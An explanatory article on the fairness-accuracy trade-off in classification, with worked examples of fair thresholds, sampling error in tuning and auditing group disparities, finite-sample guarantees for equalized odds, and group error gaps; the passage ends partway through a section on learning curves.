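# The fairness-accuracy trade-off for classifiers trained on limited data

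## Frontiers, estimates and what limited data changes

A classifier is a rule that turns information about a person into a yes-or-no decision. Lenders use classifiers to choose whom to offer credit, courts use them to forecast reoffending, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. Developers usually build a classifier from past cases and try to minimize its mistakes. A classifier with few mistakes may still approve one group of people much more often than another. A group fairness constraint caps such differences. The most accurate classifier within the cap usually makes more mistakes than the most accurate classifier overall, and this loss of accuracy is called the fairness-accuracy trade-off.

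If developers knew the whole population, they could calculate exactly how much accuracy they would lose by limiting the difference between groups. Each permitted level of difference has a lowest error that any allowed classifier can reach, and these pairs trace a curve called the population frontier. In practice, developers have only a finite sample, so their classifier may make more mistakes than the frontier requires, treat the groups less equally than they intended, or both.

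### Error and disparity

Each person has some features, belongs to group 1 or group 0, and has a true label, positive or negative. In lending, a positive label could mean that the person would repay. A classifier's error is the probability that its decision differs from the true label for a person drawn at random from the population.

The score function η gives the true probability, in the population, that a person with given features has a positive label. If the classifier may use group membership, η also conditions on it. A trained model's scores are estimates of η. A classifier is group-aware if it may use group membership when making decisions, and group-blind otherwise. The law sometimes forbids group-aware decisions, but they make the theory simplest, so what follows assumes a group-aware classifier unless otherwise noted.

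Three measures of unfairness recur in this literature. Demographic disparity is group 1's rate of positive decisions minus group 0's, and demographic parity holds when it is zero. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, such as loan applicants who would repay. Equalized odds is stricter and requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (the approval rate among people with a positive label) and equal false positive rates (the approval rate among people with a negative label).

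Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little training data on the second group. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the two groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one. Demographic parity still has the simplest mathematics of the three, so it is the best case for showing where a frontier comes from.

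### Why each group gets its own threshold

Accepting a person with score η is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and rejecting that person is a mistake with probability η. Without a fairness constraint, accepting everyone whose score is above 1/2 therefore gives the fewest mistakes.

Now cap the demographic disparity. The best rule still has a single cut-off within each group, and Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove this with an exchange argument. Suppose a rule rejects someone in group 1 with a score of 0.7 and accepts someone in the same group with a score of 0.5. Swap the two decisions. The group's rate of positive decisions stays the same, and so does the disparity, but the expected number of mistakes falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Such a swap is always available unless the rule accepts exactly the people above some threshold. (For certain other fairness measures, which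 count the benefit or harm of a decision to the person concerned, Wilms and Heitz show that the best rule can accept the people *below* a threshold.)

It remains to choose the two thresholds. Suppose group 1 has the higher rate of positive decisions, and put a price λ on each unit of disparity, so that the aim is now to minimize error plus λ times disparity. Let p1 and p0 be the two groups' shares of the population. Accepting a person with score η instead of rejecting them saves 2η − 1 in expected mistakes. In group 1 it also widens the disparity, by an amount proportional to 1/p1, because one decision moves the rate of a small group more than that of a large one. Acceptance is therefore worthwhile only if 2η − 1 exceeds λ/p1. In group 0 an acceptance narrows the disparity and earns a rebate of λ/p0. Rearranging gives the two thresholds:

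- group 1: accept if η > 1/2 + λ/(2p1)
- group 0: accept if η > 1/2 − λ/(2p0)

With λ at zero, both thresholds are 1/2. The developer raises λ until the disparity falls to the tolerance α, the largest disparity the constraint permits, which gives the optimal fair classifier. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive the same form from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given false alarm rate. The lemma applies because error and disparity are both sums over individual decisions, so minimizing error while capping disparity is the same kind of problem as maximizing a test's power while capping its false alarms. This derivation requires scores that vary continuously. If many people share the threshold score, the optimal rule may have to accept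 some of them by lottery.

The same reasoning applies to equal opportunity. Accepting a person counts toward the gap in proportion to η, the probability that their label is positive. The penalty for accepting someone in group 1 is therefore λη/q1, where q1 is the share of the population who are in group 1 and have a positive label. With q0 defined the same way for group 0, the thresholds become 1/(2 − λ/q1) for group 1 and 1/(2 + λ/q0) for group 0.

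The multiplier λ is also the slope of the frontier. Let the rule with multiplier λ have error E and disparity α. Since it has the lowest possible total of error plus λ times disparity, any other classifier, with error E′ and disparity α′, must satisfy

E′ ≥ E − λ(α′ − α).

On a graph of error against disparity, the right-hand side of the inequality is a straight line through the point (α, E) with slope −λ, and no classifier lies below it. The frontier touches the line at that point and, if it is smooth there, has the same slope. λ is therefore the amount by which error falls when a developer allows one more unit of disparity. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) bases its measure of a trained classifier's performance on this inequality. Zeng and colleagues prove in their work on linear constraints that the frontier is convex,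 so each further equal cut in disparity raises error by at least as much as the one before.

### A frontier worked out in full

Suppose the two groups are equally large, so that p1 = p0 = 1/2, and that scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. On average, 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 have a positive label.

With both thresholds at 0.5, the rule accepts 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent of group 1 and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of group 0, a disparity of 0.25. Averaging the smaller of η and 1 − η over either group gives an error of 0.2875. No classifier can have a lower error, because these mistakes come from people whose features leave their label uncertain.

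With equal groups the thresholds under a constraint are simply 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. The acceptance rates are then (0.5 − λ)/0.8 and (0.3 + λ)/0.8, so the disparity is 0.25 − 2.5λ. Meeting a tolerance α takes λ = 0.4(0.25 − α). The extra mistakes come from people whose scores lie between 0.5 and the new threshold. Each of them adds twice their distance from 0.5 to the expected mistakes, which sums to 1.25λ² in each group. Substituting for λ gives the frontier:

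error = 0.2875 + 0.2(0.25 − α)², for α between 0 and 0.25.

Its derivative with respect to α is −0.4(0.25 − α), which is −λ, as it should be.

| Disparity α | λ | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Error | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2875 | 0.172 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.2880 | 0.120 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.2895 | 0.069 |
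| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.2920 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.2955 | −0.033 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.3000 | −0.083 |

Exact parity lowers accuracy by 0.0125, or one to two extra mistakes per hundred people. Reducing the gap in acceptance rates from 0.25 to 0.20 lowers accuracy by only 0.0005, while reducing it from 0.05 to 0 lowers accuracy by nine times as much. The choice of fairness measure also matters. When the acceptance rates are equal, the equal opportunity gap in the last column has changed sign, and people in group 1 who would repay now have the lower chance of approval, 67 percent against 75.

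Everything in the table follows from the shares and the distribution of scores in each group. Wilms and Heitz stress that the location of the frontier depends on the population, the decision-maker's goals and the fairness measure, not on the training method. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how one model's errors fall on two groups. They also start from the point that drawing the frontier requires full knowledge of the data distribution.

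### Setting the thresholds from a sample

Suppose instead that a developer knows the score function and the group shares, but not how many people have each score. The developer draws 100 people from each group, computes their scores, and adjusts λ until the groups' acceptance rates are equal in the sample.

Near parity, each group's true acceptance rate is about one half. The rate in a sample of 100 therefore has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025. The difference between the rates in two independent samples has twice that variance, 0.005, and so a standard deviation of about 0.07. When the developer tunes the observed difference to zero, the true disparity must offset the chance difference in the sample, so it also has a standard deviation of about 0.07. In roughly 16 percent of samples, a rule with equal observed rates has a true disparity of more than 0.10 in either direction.

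The split between the groups matters as much as the total sample size. If the 200 people sampled from the same population were 180 from group 1 and 20 from group 0, the variance would be 0.25/180 + 0.25/20, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.12, and the true disparity would exceed 0.10 in about 40 percent of samples. More data on group 1 would hardly help, since the 20 people from group 0 alone produce a standard deviation of 0.11.

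Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside in 2016. They reasoned that the joint distribution of decision, group and label consists of only eight numbers, which a developer can estimate very accurately if groups and labels are reasonably balanced. In their example, about 5,000 people per group bring the standard deviation down to 0.01. Assuming that much data is reasonable for a national credit bureau but not for a small lender or a small minority group.

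These misjudged thresholds reduce accuracy very little on average. The mean error over repeated samples is about 0.301 with 100 people per group and 0.303 with 180 in one group and 20 in the other, against 0.300 for the exact rule. The differences are small because a wrong λ mostly trades error against disparity. For example, if the developer wanted a disparity of 0.10, which requires λ = 0.06, but the sample led to λ = 0.03, the true disparity would be 0.175 and the error 0.2886. These values satisfy the frontier equation exactly, so no classifier with that disparity has a lower error, but the disparity exceeds the developer's tolerance. The usual remedy is to aim below the tolerance by a safety margin, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

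The frontier ends at λ = 0.10, which matters to anyone aiming at exact parity. A developer who overshoots to λ = 0.128 produces a disparity of 0.07 in favor of group 0, with an error of 0.308. A rule with the same disparity in favor of group 1 has an error of 0.294. If the constraint applies to the size of the disparity regardless of its direction, overshooting increases error unnecessarily.

Using the wrong group shares also reduces accuracy. Suppose the developer with 180 people from one group and 20 from the other takes the sample at face value and puts p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.1 into the formula. Even if the developer knows the scores perfectly, the formula then gives parity thresholds of 0.52 and 0.32. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 60 percent, so parity holds, but the error in the real population is 0.308. Nearly all the adjustment falls on the group with 20 people because the formula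 gives that group so little weight.

### When the scores are wrong

In practice, developers also have to learn the score function, and errors in it can lower accuracy without breaking parity. Suppose the trained model gives a random fifth of each group, perhaps people with unusual histories, scores that are unrelated to their true ones but have the same distribution as the rest of their group's. The thresholds 0.6 and 0.4 still accept half of each group, so parity holds exactly. But decisions for the misjudged fifth are wrong half the time, which raises the overall error from 0.30 to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34.

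This classifier is off the frontier, and changing the thresholds cannot put it there. Even with no fairness constraint, the lowest error that any pair of thresholds can reach with these scores is about 0.324, while the true scores allow 0.300 at full parity. Better scores would improve accuracy here without reducing fairness, whereas a developer on the frontier can improve one only by giving up some of the other.

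Some errors in the scores do less harm. If the model underrates everyone in group 0 by 0.05 and the developer applies a threshold of 0.4 to that group and 0.6 to the other, the effective threshold for group 0 is 0.45. The disparity becomes 0.0625 and the error 0.2953, which is less than 0.001 above the frontier at that disparity. The model still ranks people correctly within each group, so the underrating mainly harms fairness. Errors that scramble the ranking do more harm to accuracy.

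Zeng and colleagues study minimax rates, the fastest speeds at which any method can approach the optimal fair classifier as data accumulate. They find the same two components, one from estimating the scores and one from estimating the thresholds.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, use "aleatoric discrimination" for the frontier, the limit set by the data distribution, and "epistemic discrimination" for a classifier's shortfall from it. On two standard datasets, Adult (census records on income) and COMPAS (criminal records), they found that the best existing fairness methods came very close to the limit. But they trained the classifiers on each entire dataset and resampled the test cases from the same data to remove estimation error. The result therefore supports the claim that the methods work when data are plentiful, but it isn't evidence of how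 close they come to the limit with 200 people.

In a further experiment, each feature was deleted with a probability of 10 percent in one group and up to 70 percent in the other, and missing values were replaced with the most common value. The estimated frontier itself fell to lower accuracy, whereas a small sample only makes the frontier harder to reach. Collecting data on more people with equally incomplete records would not reverse the drop, because the features now hold less information about the label.

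### Measuring a finished classifier

Sampling affects what an auditor observes as well as which classifier the developer ends up with. The exact parity rule, with thresholds 0.6 and 0.4, has a true disparity of zero. But if an auditor tests it on 100 new people from each group, the observed disparity has a standard deviation of about 0.07, by the same calculation as before.

The two errors are the same size here, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. A larger test sample measures the classifier's disparity more precisely but does not change the classifier. If training left a true disparity of 0.07, a test on a million cases will still find a disparity of about 0.07. Removing it takes more or better training data, or different thresholds. When the developer and auditor each use their own 100 people per group, the errors combine, and the observed disparity of a rule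 tuned for parity has a standard deviation of about 0.10.

Reusing the training sample for the audit is worse. The developer tuned the observed disparity to zero on that sample, so the measured disparity would be zero whatever the true value. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, avoid this by setting the thresholds on one part of their data and estimating error and disparity on the other. An estimated frontier can have both problems, and Wilms and Heitz expect it to vary with the prediction model's imperfections as well as with the finite test set.

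Auditors often report the size of a disparity without its sign, which biases the estimate upward. In the example, a perfectly equal classifier shows an average absolute disparity of about 0.06 with 100 test cases per group, and 0.09 with 180 in one group and 20 in the other. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes this problem in audits that compare many groups, where chance variation inflates the measured differences, especially when some groups are small. Groups defined by race and ten-year age band often contained a single person. A developer who retrains under a tighter constraint because of the inflated figure may be correcting a difference that doesn't exist, and will probably make the model worse for every group.

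The opposite mistake, missing a real disparity, is at least as likely. Suppose a classifier has a true disparity of 0.10, and an auditor flags it only if the observed disparity is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 100 people in each group, the auditor misses it about seven times in ten. With groups of 180 and 20, the auditor misses it nearly nine times in ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys that found both random fluctuation flagged as bias and real disparities overlooked in practice. Confidence intervals at least make the uncertainty visible. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) derives an interval for a measured disparity. This interval widens as the sample shrinks, and also as the smaller group's share of the sample shrinks.

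Equal opportunity is harder to measure than demographic disparity because it uses only people with a positive label. Among 100 test cases from each group, the example has about 60 such people in group 1 and 40 in group 0, and the standard deviation of the measured gap is about 0.09. The accuracy lost by imposing parity is also hard to measure. The parity rule and the unconstrained rule decide differently for one person in eight. If an auditor runs both on the same 200 people, the measured difference in error has a standard deviation of 0.025, twice the true difference of 0.0125. In many such audits, parity would appear to leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it.

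*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) says that the literature has paid more attention to small groups in training data than to those in test data. In its case study of juvenile reoffending, the uncertainty for small groups was often too large to support any statement about fairness, even after the researchers dropped groups below a minimum size. They conclude that broad representation is at least as important in the test set as in the training set.

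## Equalized odds learned from a training set: the first guarantees

Equalized odds is harder to learn from a sample than demographic parity. It covers both true and false positive rates, so with two groups the data divide into four cells, one for each combination of group and label, and the rate in each cell has its own sampling error. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) examines what a developer can guarantee with only a finite training set, a problem that Hardt and colleagues had set aside.

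### Why a sample cannot certify exact equality

The equalized odds gap is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. As with demographic parity, equal rates in a sample don't guarantee that the gap in the population is exactly zero. Requiring equal rates in the sample isn't sensible either. Suppose the sample has two people with a positive label in group 0 and three in group 1. The true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in group 0 and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in group 1, so a deterministic classifier can match them only by accepting all five people or none.

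Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a gap of up to α. They measure it using the rates within each cell, because measuring it in shares of the whole population would let developers neglect small cells. Under the population-based measure, with a tolerance of 0.10, a classifier could reject everyone in a cell that held 1 percent of the population and still pass.

Take a single classifier that the developer fixed before looking at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap in the sample differs from its gap in the population by at most

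2√(ln(16/δ) / (nq)).

Here n is the sample size and q is the smallest cell's share of the population, so nq is the expected number of people in that cell. The formula holds only if nq is above 8 ln(8/δ), where δ is the failure probability. For δ = 0.05, this is about 41 people.

If a lender's smaller group makes up 10 percent of applicants and 20 percent of each group would default, the smallest cell, defaulters in the smaller group, holds 2 percent of applicants. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the acceptance rate in that cell alone, assuming the true rate is one half.

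| Sample size | People expected in the smallest cell | Bound on the gap's sampling error (δ = 0.05) | Standard deviation from that cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | does not apply | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.34 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.034 | 0.0035 |

With four equal cells, 10,000 applicants would bring the bound down to 0.096. This lender needs 125,000.

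The bound is nearly ten times the standard deviation, so it is very loose for this lender. It has to hold for every possible population, and its proof adds up the worst cases in all four cells. But the values in both columns shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in the smallest cell, and a better proof would not change that rate.

### Correcting a finished classifier

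Developers who already have a classifier would usually prefer to keep it and adjust its decisions afterward, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a population in which this adjustment does badly. Half the people have a positive label. Group membership alone predicts the label correctly for, say, 90 percent of people, and a single other feature predicts it correctly for 80 percent, with independent errors. When the two disagree, group membership is more often right. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the feature, accepting everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. Its error is 10 percent and its equalized odds gap is 1, the largest possible.

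This classifier's decisions contain the same information as people's group membership, so a correction that uses only those two can equalize the groups only by ignoring both, which raises the error to 50 percent. Yet a classifier that used the other feature alone would satisfy equalized odds exactly with an error of 20 percent.

More data would not help, because the example already assumes that the developer knows the whole population. The problem arises because yes-or-no decisions discard the scores. Hardt and colleagues had shown that correcting the true scores gives the best fair classifier. But developers with limited data often have to use a simple model, and correcting that model's scores may not give the best fair classifier. In the same population, the best linear model with only one input uses group membership, so its scores contain no information about the other feature.

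This rules out a general guarantee, though such failures may be rare in practice. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) cites an empirical study by Cruz and Hardt (2024) in which adjusting models after training gave better trade-offs on real data than training them under a fairness constraint. Xian and Zhao infer that the scores of ordinary trained models are usually good enough.

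### Constrained training followed by correction

Woodworth and colleagues' own procedure does both, using a separate half of the data for each step:

1. On the first half, consider only the classifiers in some chosen family whose sample gap is below a small tolerance, and pick the one with the fewest errors.
2. On the second half, set four probabilities of final acceptance, one for each combination of group and first-step decision. Choose them to minimize error, again keeping the sample gap below a small tolerance.

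In the constructed population, the first step would exclude the rule based on group membership and choose the one based on the other feature. The tolerances are above zero because even a classifier that is exactly fair in the population will usually have some gap in a sample. They shrink in proportion to 1/√(nq), which keeps them just wide enough for such a classifier to pass with high probability.

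The bound in the table doesn't yet apply to the trained classifier, because it assumes that the developer chose the classifier before seeing the sample. Training picks a classifier for its performance on the sample, which favors classifiers that did well by chance. Similarly, one particular person is unlikely to flip ten heads in a row, but if a thousand people each flip a coin ten times, somebody probably will.

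The usual answer is uniform convergence, a guarantee that sample figures are close to population figures for every classifier in the family at once, including whichever one training picks. This makes the bound wider, because N classifiers give N chances of being misled, and ln(16/δ) becomes ln(16N/δ). For a million classifiers and 200 people in the smallest cell, the bound rises from 0.34 to 0.63. Linear rules and many other families contain infinitely many classifiers, so their bounds replace ln N with a measure of flexibility, the VC dimension V, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules with 20 inputs, V is 21.

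With these tools, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the final classifier satisfies both of the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier in the family + C₁√((V + ln(1/δ)) / (nq))

gap ≤ C₂√(ln(1/δ) / (nq))

C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. The "best fair classifier" is the most accurate one in the family that satisfies equalized odds exactly. If the family is too simple, that classifier may be well above the population frontier.

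The error, like the gap, depends on the size of the smallest cell, even though errors in a small cell hardly affect total error. The excess error after the first step depends only on n, but that step can leave a gap whose size depends on q, and removing the gap lowers accuracy. To remove a gap of g, the second step can randomize some decisions until both groups have the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. No rate moves by more than g, so the error rises by at most g. For the lender with 10,000 applicants and a linear rule with 20 inputs, the main part of the error term is √(21/200) = 0.32, before multiplying by C₁. With four equal cells it would be 0.09.

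Learning a classifier within ε of the best error and within α of equalized odds takes a sample on the order of (V/ε² + 1/α²)/q. Halving the permitted gap α quadruples the fairness term, 1/(α²q). Woodworth and colleagues' test for detecting a gap of α in a finished classifier also needs a sample on the order of 1/(α²q), so by this measure achieving near-equality takes about as much data as checking for it.

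The second step keeps V out of the bound on the gap because it adjusts only four numbers. The first step searches the whole family and can leave a gap that grows with the family's flexibility. Woodworth and colleagues prove this with another construction. One classifier in the family is exactly fair but misclassifies 4.6 percent of people in every cell. A million others are perfect except in the smallest cell, where each misclassifies its own random 4.6 percent. With 200 people from that cell in the sample, each of the million should make about nine mistakes and has roughly one chance in ten thousand of making none. About a hundred of them will therefore make no mistakes in the sample. They will also have no gap in the sample, so the constraint doesn't exclude them, and training picks one of them even though its true gap is 0.046.

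Woodworth and colleagues take this as evidence that their upper bound for the first step has the right form. The match is only partial, since the gap in the construction shrinks as 1/(nq) and the upper bound as 1/√(nq), so skipping the correction may be less harmful than the upper bound suggests. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* still adopted the two-step idea in 2020 for group membership records with deliberately added noise, because the first step's guarantee again depended on the complexity of the family.

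### The reductions method

The first step is impractical because finding the classifier with the fewest errors under the constraint is computationally infeasible for almost any interesting family. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) turned the task into a series of ordinary training runs. This needs only a learning algorithm that accepts different penalties for different mistakes. Each constraint has a multiplier, like λ on the population frontier. If the current classifier accepts too many defaulters from group 1, the multiplier for that constraint goes up, which raises the penalty for accepting them, and the developer retrains. After many rounds, the final rule makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random from those trained.

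The constraints compare each cell's acceptance rate with the rate for everyone who has the same label. In the population, the two rates may differ by at most a tolerance c, which is zero for exact equalized odds. On the sample, the method permits c plus a slack of

C′(1/√(people in the cell) + 1/√(people with that label)),

so smaller cells get more slack. (The square roots apply to most common families.) Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the population is then within about 1/√n of the best fair classifier's, and each rate is within c plus about 1/√(people in the cell) of the overall rate for that label. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and they assume that the developer runs enough rounds and that the learning algorithm finds the lowest-cost classifier each time.

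The error bound no longer depends on the size of the smallest cell, as it did in the two-step procedure, because there is no correction step to turn a leftover gap into errors. In exchange, the fairness bound again depends on how flexible the family is, through C′.

The slack keeps an unlucky sample from ruling out a classifier that is fair in the population, but it also means that the true disparity may exceed c. Guarantees that hold at the stated tolerance need a safety margin instead of slack.

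The theorem's slack is large. For a total failure probability of 0.05 with two groups, C′ must be at least 3.8, even without counting the flexibility of the family. A cell of 200 people then has a slack of at least 0.27, and a slack of 0.001 would take more than 14 million people in the cell. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues set the slack between 0.001 and 0.1 on datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people. They reduced disparity substantially on the test data with little effect on error, except on Dutch census data, where error rose the most in relative terms. These results are good evidence that the method works on datasets of this size, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because it requires much more slack than the strictest runs allowed.

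### Guarantees that start from existing scores

Labels are often scarce. A lender learns who repays only after making the loans, but has the features of every applicant. Features are enough to control disparity under demographic parity, since the criterion doesn't involve labels. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, proved this for classifiers that may decline to decide a set share of cases and leave them to a person. Their method takes any existing scores and sets the thresholds with new, unlabeled data. The remaining disparity shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of unlabeled people in each group, however poor the scores are. Poor scores affect only accuracy, and the bound on excess error includes their average absolute error. Developers may also sample each group separately, collecting more unlabeled data on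 a small group until the groups are balanced.

The experiments are consistent with this. The method reduced disparities on Adult and on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, but the German results varied much more between repetitions. Schreuder and Chzhen attribute this to the dataset's small size. They used 200 people to set the thresholds and another 200 for testing, so some of the variation must come from the small test set.

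Equalized odds needs labels or a substitute for them, and Xian and Zhao substitute predicted probabilities. They train one model for the label and another for each person's chance of belonging to each cell, then choose the adjustments on unlabeled data. Their framework covers more than two groups and more than two decisions, and works for both group-aware and group-blind classifiers. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, the disparity exceeds the tolerance α by at most a term proportional to 1/(q√n). This is a weaker guarantee than 1/√(nq). For the lender with 10,000 applicants, the term is 0.5 instead of 0.07, leaving out constants and logarithms. The weaker form is probably avoidable when the data include both groups and labels, since Woodworth and colleagues' correction step has a stronger guarantee there.

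Xian and Zhao's error bound also contains a term proportional to 1/α, so estimation error matters more when the tolerance α is strict. Such a factor can arise from a simple repair. Suppose sampling error makes the optimal fair classifier appear to have a disparity of α + 0.02. Mixing it with a rule that treats everyone alike brings the apparent disparity back to α, but the mixture has to use that rule in 0.02/(α + 0.02) of cases, which is 17 percent when α is 0.10 and 67 percent when α is 0.01. Woodworth et al. and Agarwal et al. avoid the factor by relaxing the fairness constraint on the sample.

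These results take the predictions as given. Errors in the label scores can raise the classifier's error by at most their average absolute size, and errors in the predicted cell probabilities can also violate the fairness constraint. For equalized odds, those probabilities depend on the label scores even when the developer knows everyone's group, so bad scores can harm fairness as well as accuracy. Xian and Zhao prove that inexact cell probabilities are enough for fairness if they are multicalibrated, meaning correct on average among people who receive the same predictions. Checking for multicalibration requires labeled data, including some from the smallest cell. By contrast, Woodworth and colleagues' second step uses the true labels directly, so its fairness guarantee needs no assumption about the scores.

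*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends both approaches to tasks with more than two classes, such as sorting people into income brackets. Its training method builds on the reductions approach and has a similar guarantee, with sampling terms for each group. A rare label within a group still weakens the guarantee, because it increases the factor that multiplies those terms. The guarantee assumes only that training comes close to solving the optimization problem, and requires nothing of existing scores.

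Zhang and colleagues' method for correcting finished models depends on scores, so the errors of the label model and the group model appear in the bounds on both accuracy and disparity. A larger sample for the correction step doesn't remove these errors. The method smooths the decisions slightly so that it can handle many people sharing the same score, a case that earlier theory usually excluded or handled with random noise. More smoothing makes the estimates more stable but moves the classifier away from the optimum. With the best balance, the sampling part of the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

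### Can a constraint lower test error?

A fairness constraint excludes some classifiers, and choosing from fewer classifiers usually reduces overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit accidents of its sample. The constraint might therefore improve accuracy on new cases when data are scarce. It can't lower the best error achievable in the population, so it would have to reduce estimation error by more than it raises that minimum. In the earlier example of a population frontier, the reduction would have to exceed the 0.0125 that full parity adds to the error. An improvement is most plausible when the most accurate classifier is already nearly fair.

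Equalized odds has raised accuracy in some experiments. Zhang and colleagues report gains on the Adult dataset, especially with methods that apply the constraint during training. They attribute the gains to reduced bias in the model. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain them, since the training set included about 29,000 people.

A model flexible enough to fit every training label satisfies equalized odds on the sample however badly it overfits, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. The seemingly perfect classifiers in Woodworth and colleagues' construction satisfied the constraint for the same reason. Demographic parity would exclude such a model if the groups' shares of positive labels differed enough in the sample. When a cell (one combination of group and label) has few examples, the theorems require so much slack that the equalized odds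 constraint excludes few classifiers.

Tightening the constraint can cause overfitting. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, very strict tolerances on the sample did not always make the classifier fairer on test data, and accuracy fell faster. They attribute this to sampling variance, because the adjustments have to fit the sample more closely, and to errors in the predicted group membership. Part of the fall in accuracy may also come from the trade-off that exists in the population.

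On this evidence, a developer with little data shouldn't expect a fairness constraint to improve accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with and without the constraint on random subsets of a large dataset, then comparing the two versions' errors on a large test set as the subsets shrink.

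## Group error gaps across retrained models: two sets of experiments

A guarantee has to hold for the worst possible population, so it is a poor guide to how much sampling error affects group gaps on real data. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same kind of model many times on different samples. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained models on increasingly large samples to see which gaps more data would close. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, redrew samples of a fixed size to see how many individual decisions depended on the draw. Both teams trained their models without a fairness constraint and studied error gaps, which are differences between groups in total error, false positive rate, or false negative rate (the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier rejects).

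### What an error gap consists of

Take one person with score η. The optimal decision is wrong with probability u, the smaller of η and 1 − η. Now suppose a developer draws many training samples and trains a model on each, and a share r of the models make the opposite decision, which is wrong with probability 1 − u. The person's expected error is

(1 − r)u + r(1 − u) = u + r(1 − 2u).

For a score of 0.7, u is 0.3. If one model in five rejects this person, the expected error is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

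error gap = difference in average u + difference in average r(1 − 2u).

Chen and colleagues call the unavoidable part of the error noise. They divide the rest into bias and variance, following a decomposition that Domingos published in 2000. For each person, r is the share of retrained models that don't make the optimal decision. If the majority of models makes the optimal decision, the bias is 0 and the variance is r. If the majority makes the opposite decision, the bias is 1 and the variance is 1 − r, which is subtracted because the models that disagree with the majority make the optimal decision. A group's error is the sum of its average noise, bias and signed variance, with each person's noise weighted by 1 − 2r. This weight depends on the training method, so for yes-or-no decisions the contribution of noise can't be fully separated from bias and variance. It can for squared error, where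 the weight is always 1.

As the sample grows, the retrained models come to agree, which removes variance. For most people r approaches 0, but it approaches 1 for people whom the model is too simple to classify correctly, such as those at the bend of a curved pattern that a linear model has to fit with a straight line. More data increases the expected error for these people. If r rises from 0.8 to 1 for the person with a score of 0.7, the expected error rises from 0.62 to 0.70. A more flexible model would reduce this bias, though it usually has more variance and so needs more data. Only new features reduce noise, by separating people who looked alike before.

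### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose the groups are equally large, everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.1 or 0.9, and everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.3 or 0.7. The lowest possible error is 0.10 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 0, so with a flexible model and unlimited data, the gap settles at 0.20. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if noise differs between the groups, no model has an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier.

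In this example, closing the gap with the existing features means reversing the best decision for a quarter of group 1. That group's error rises to 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, overall error rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and group 0's error does not change. A feature that predicted group 0's labels better could close the same gap by reducing that group's errors. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should constrain a model only if it is already close to optimal and they cannot measure additional features.

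Their argument applies to gaps in error, but other kinds of disparity can persist however much data is collected, even when noise is equal. In the earlier example of a population frontier, both groups have the same lowest possible error, so the gap in total error disappears as data accumulate, but the demographic disparity remains. To reduce that disparity, a developer needs a constraint or different features.

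### Learning curves for each group

To estimate what more data would do, Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of increasing size, tested them on held-out cases and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. They then fitted a curve of this form to each group's error:

error = floor + k/nᵇ

Here n is the number of training cases, and k and b describe how error falls as n grows. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, from noise and any lasting bias.

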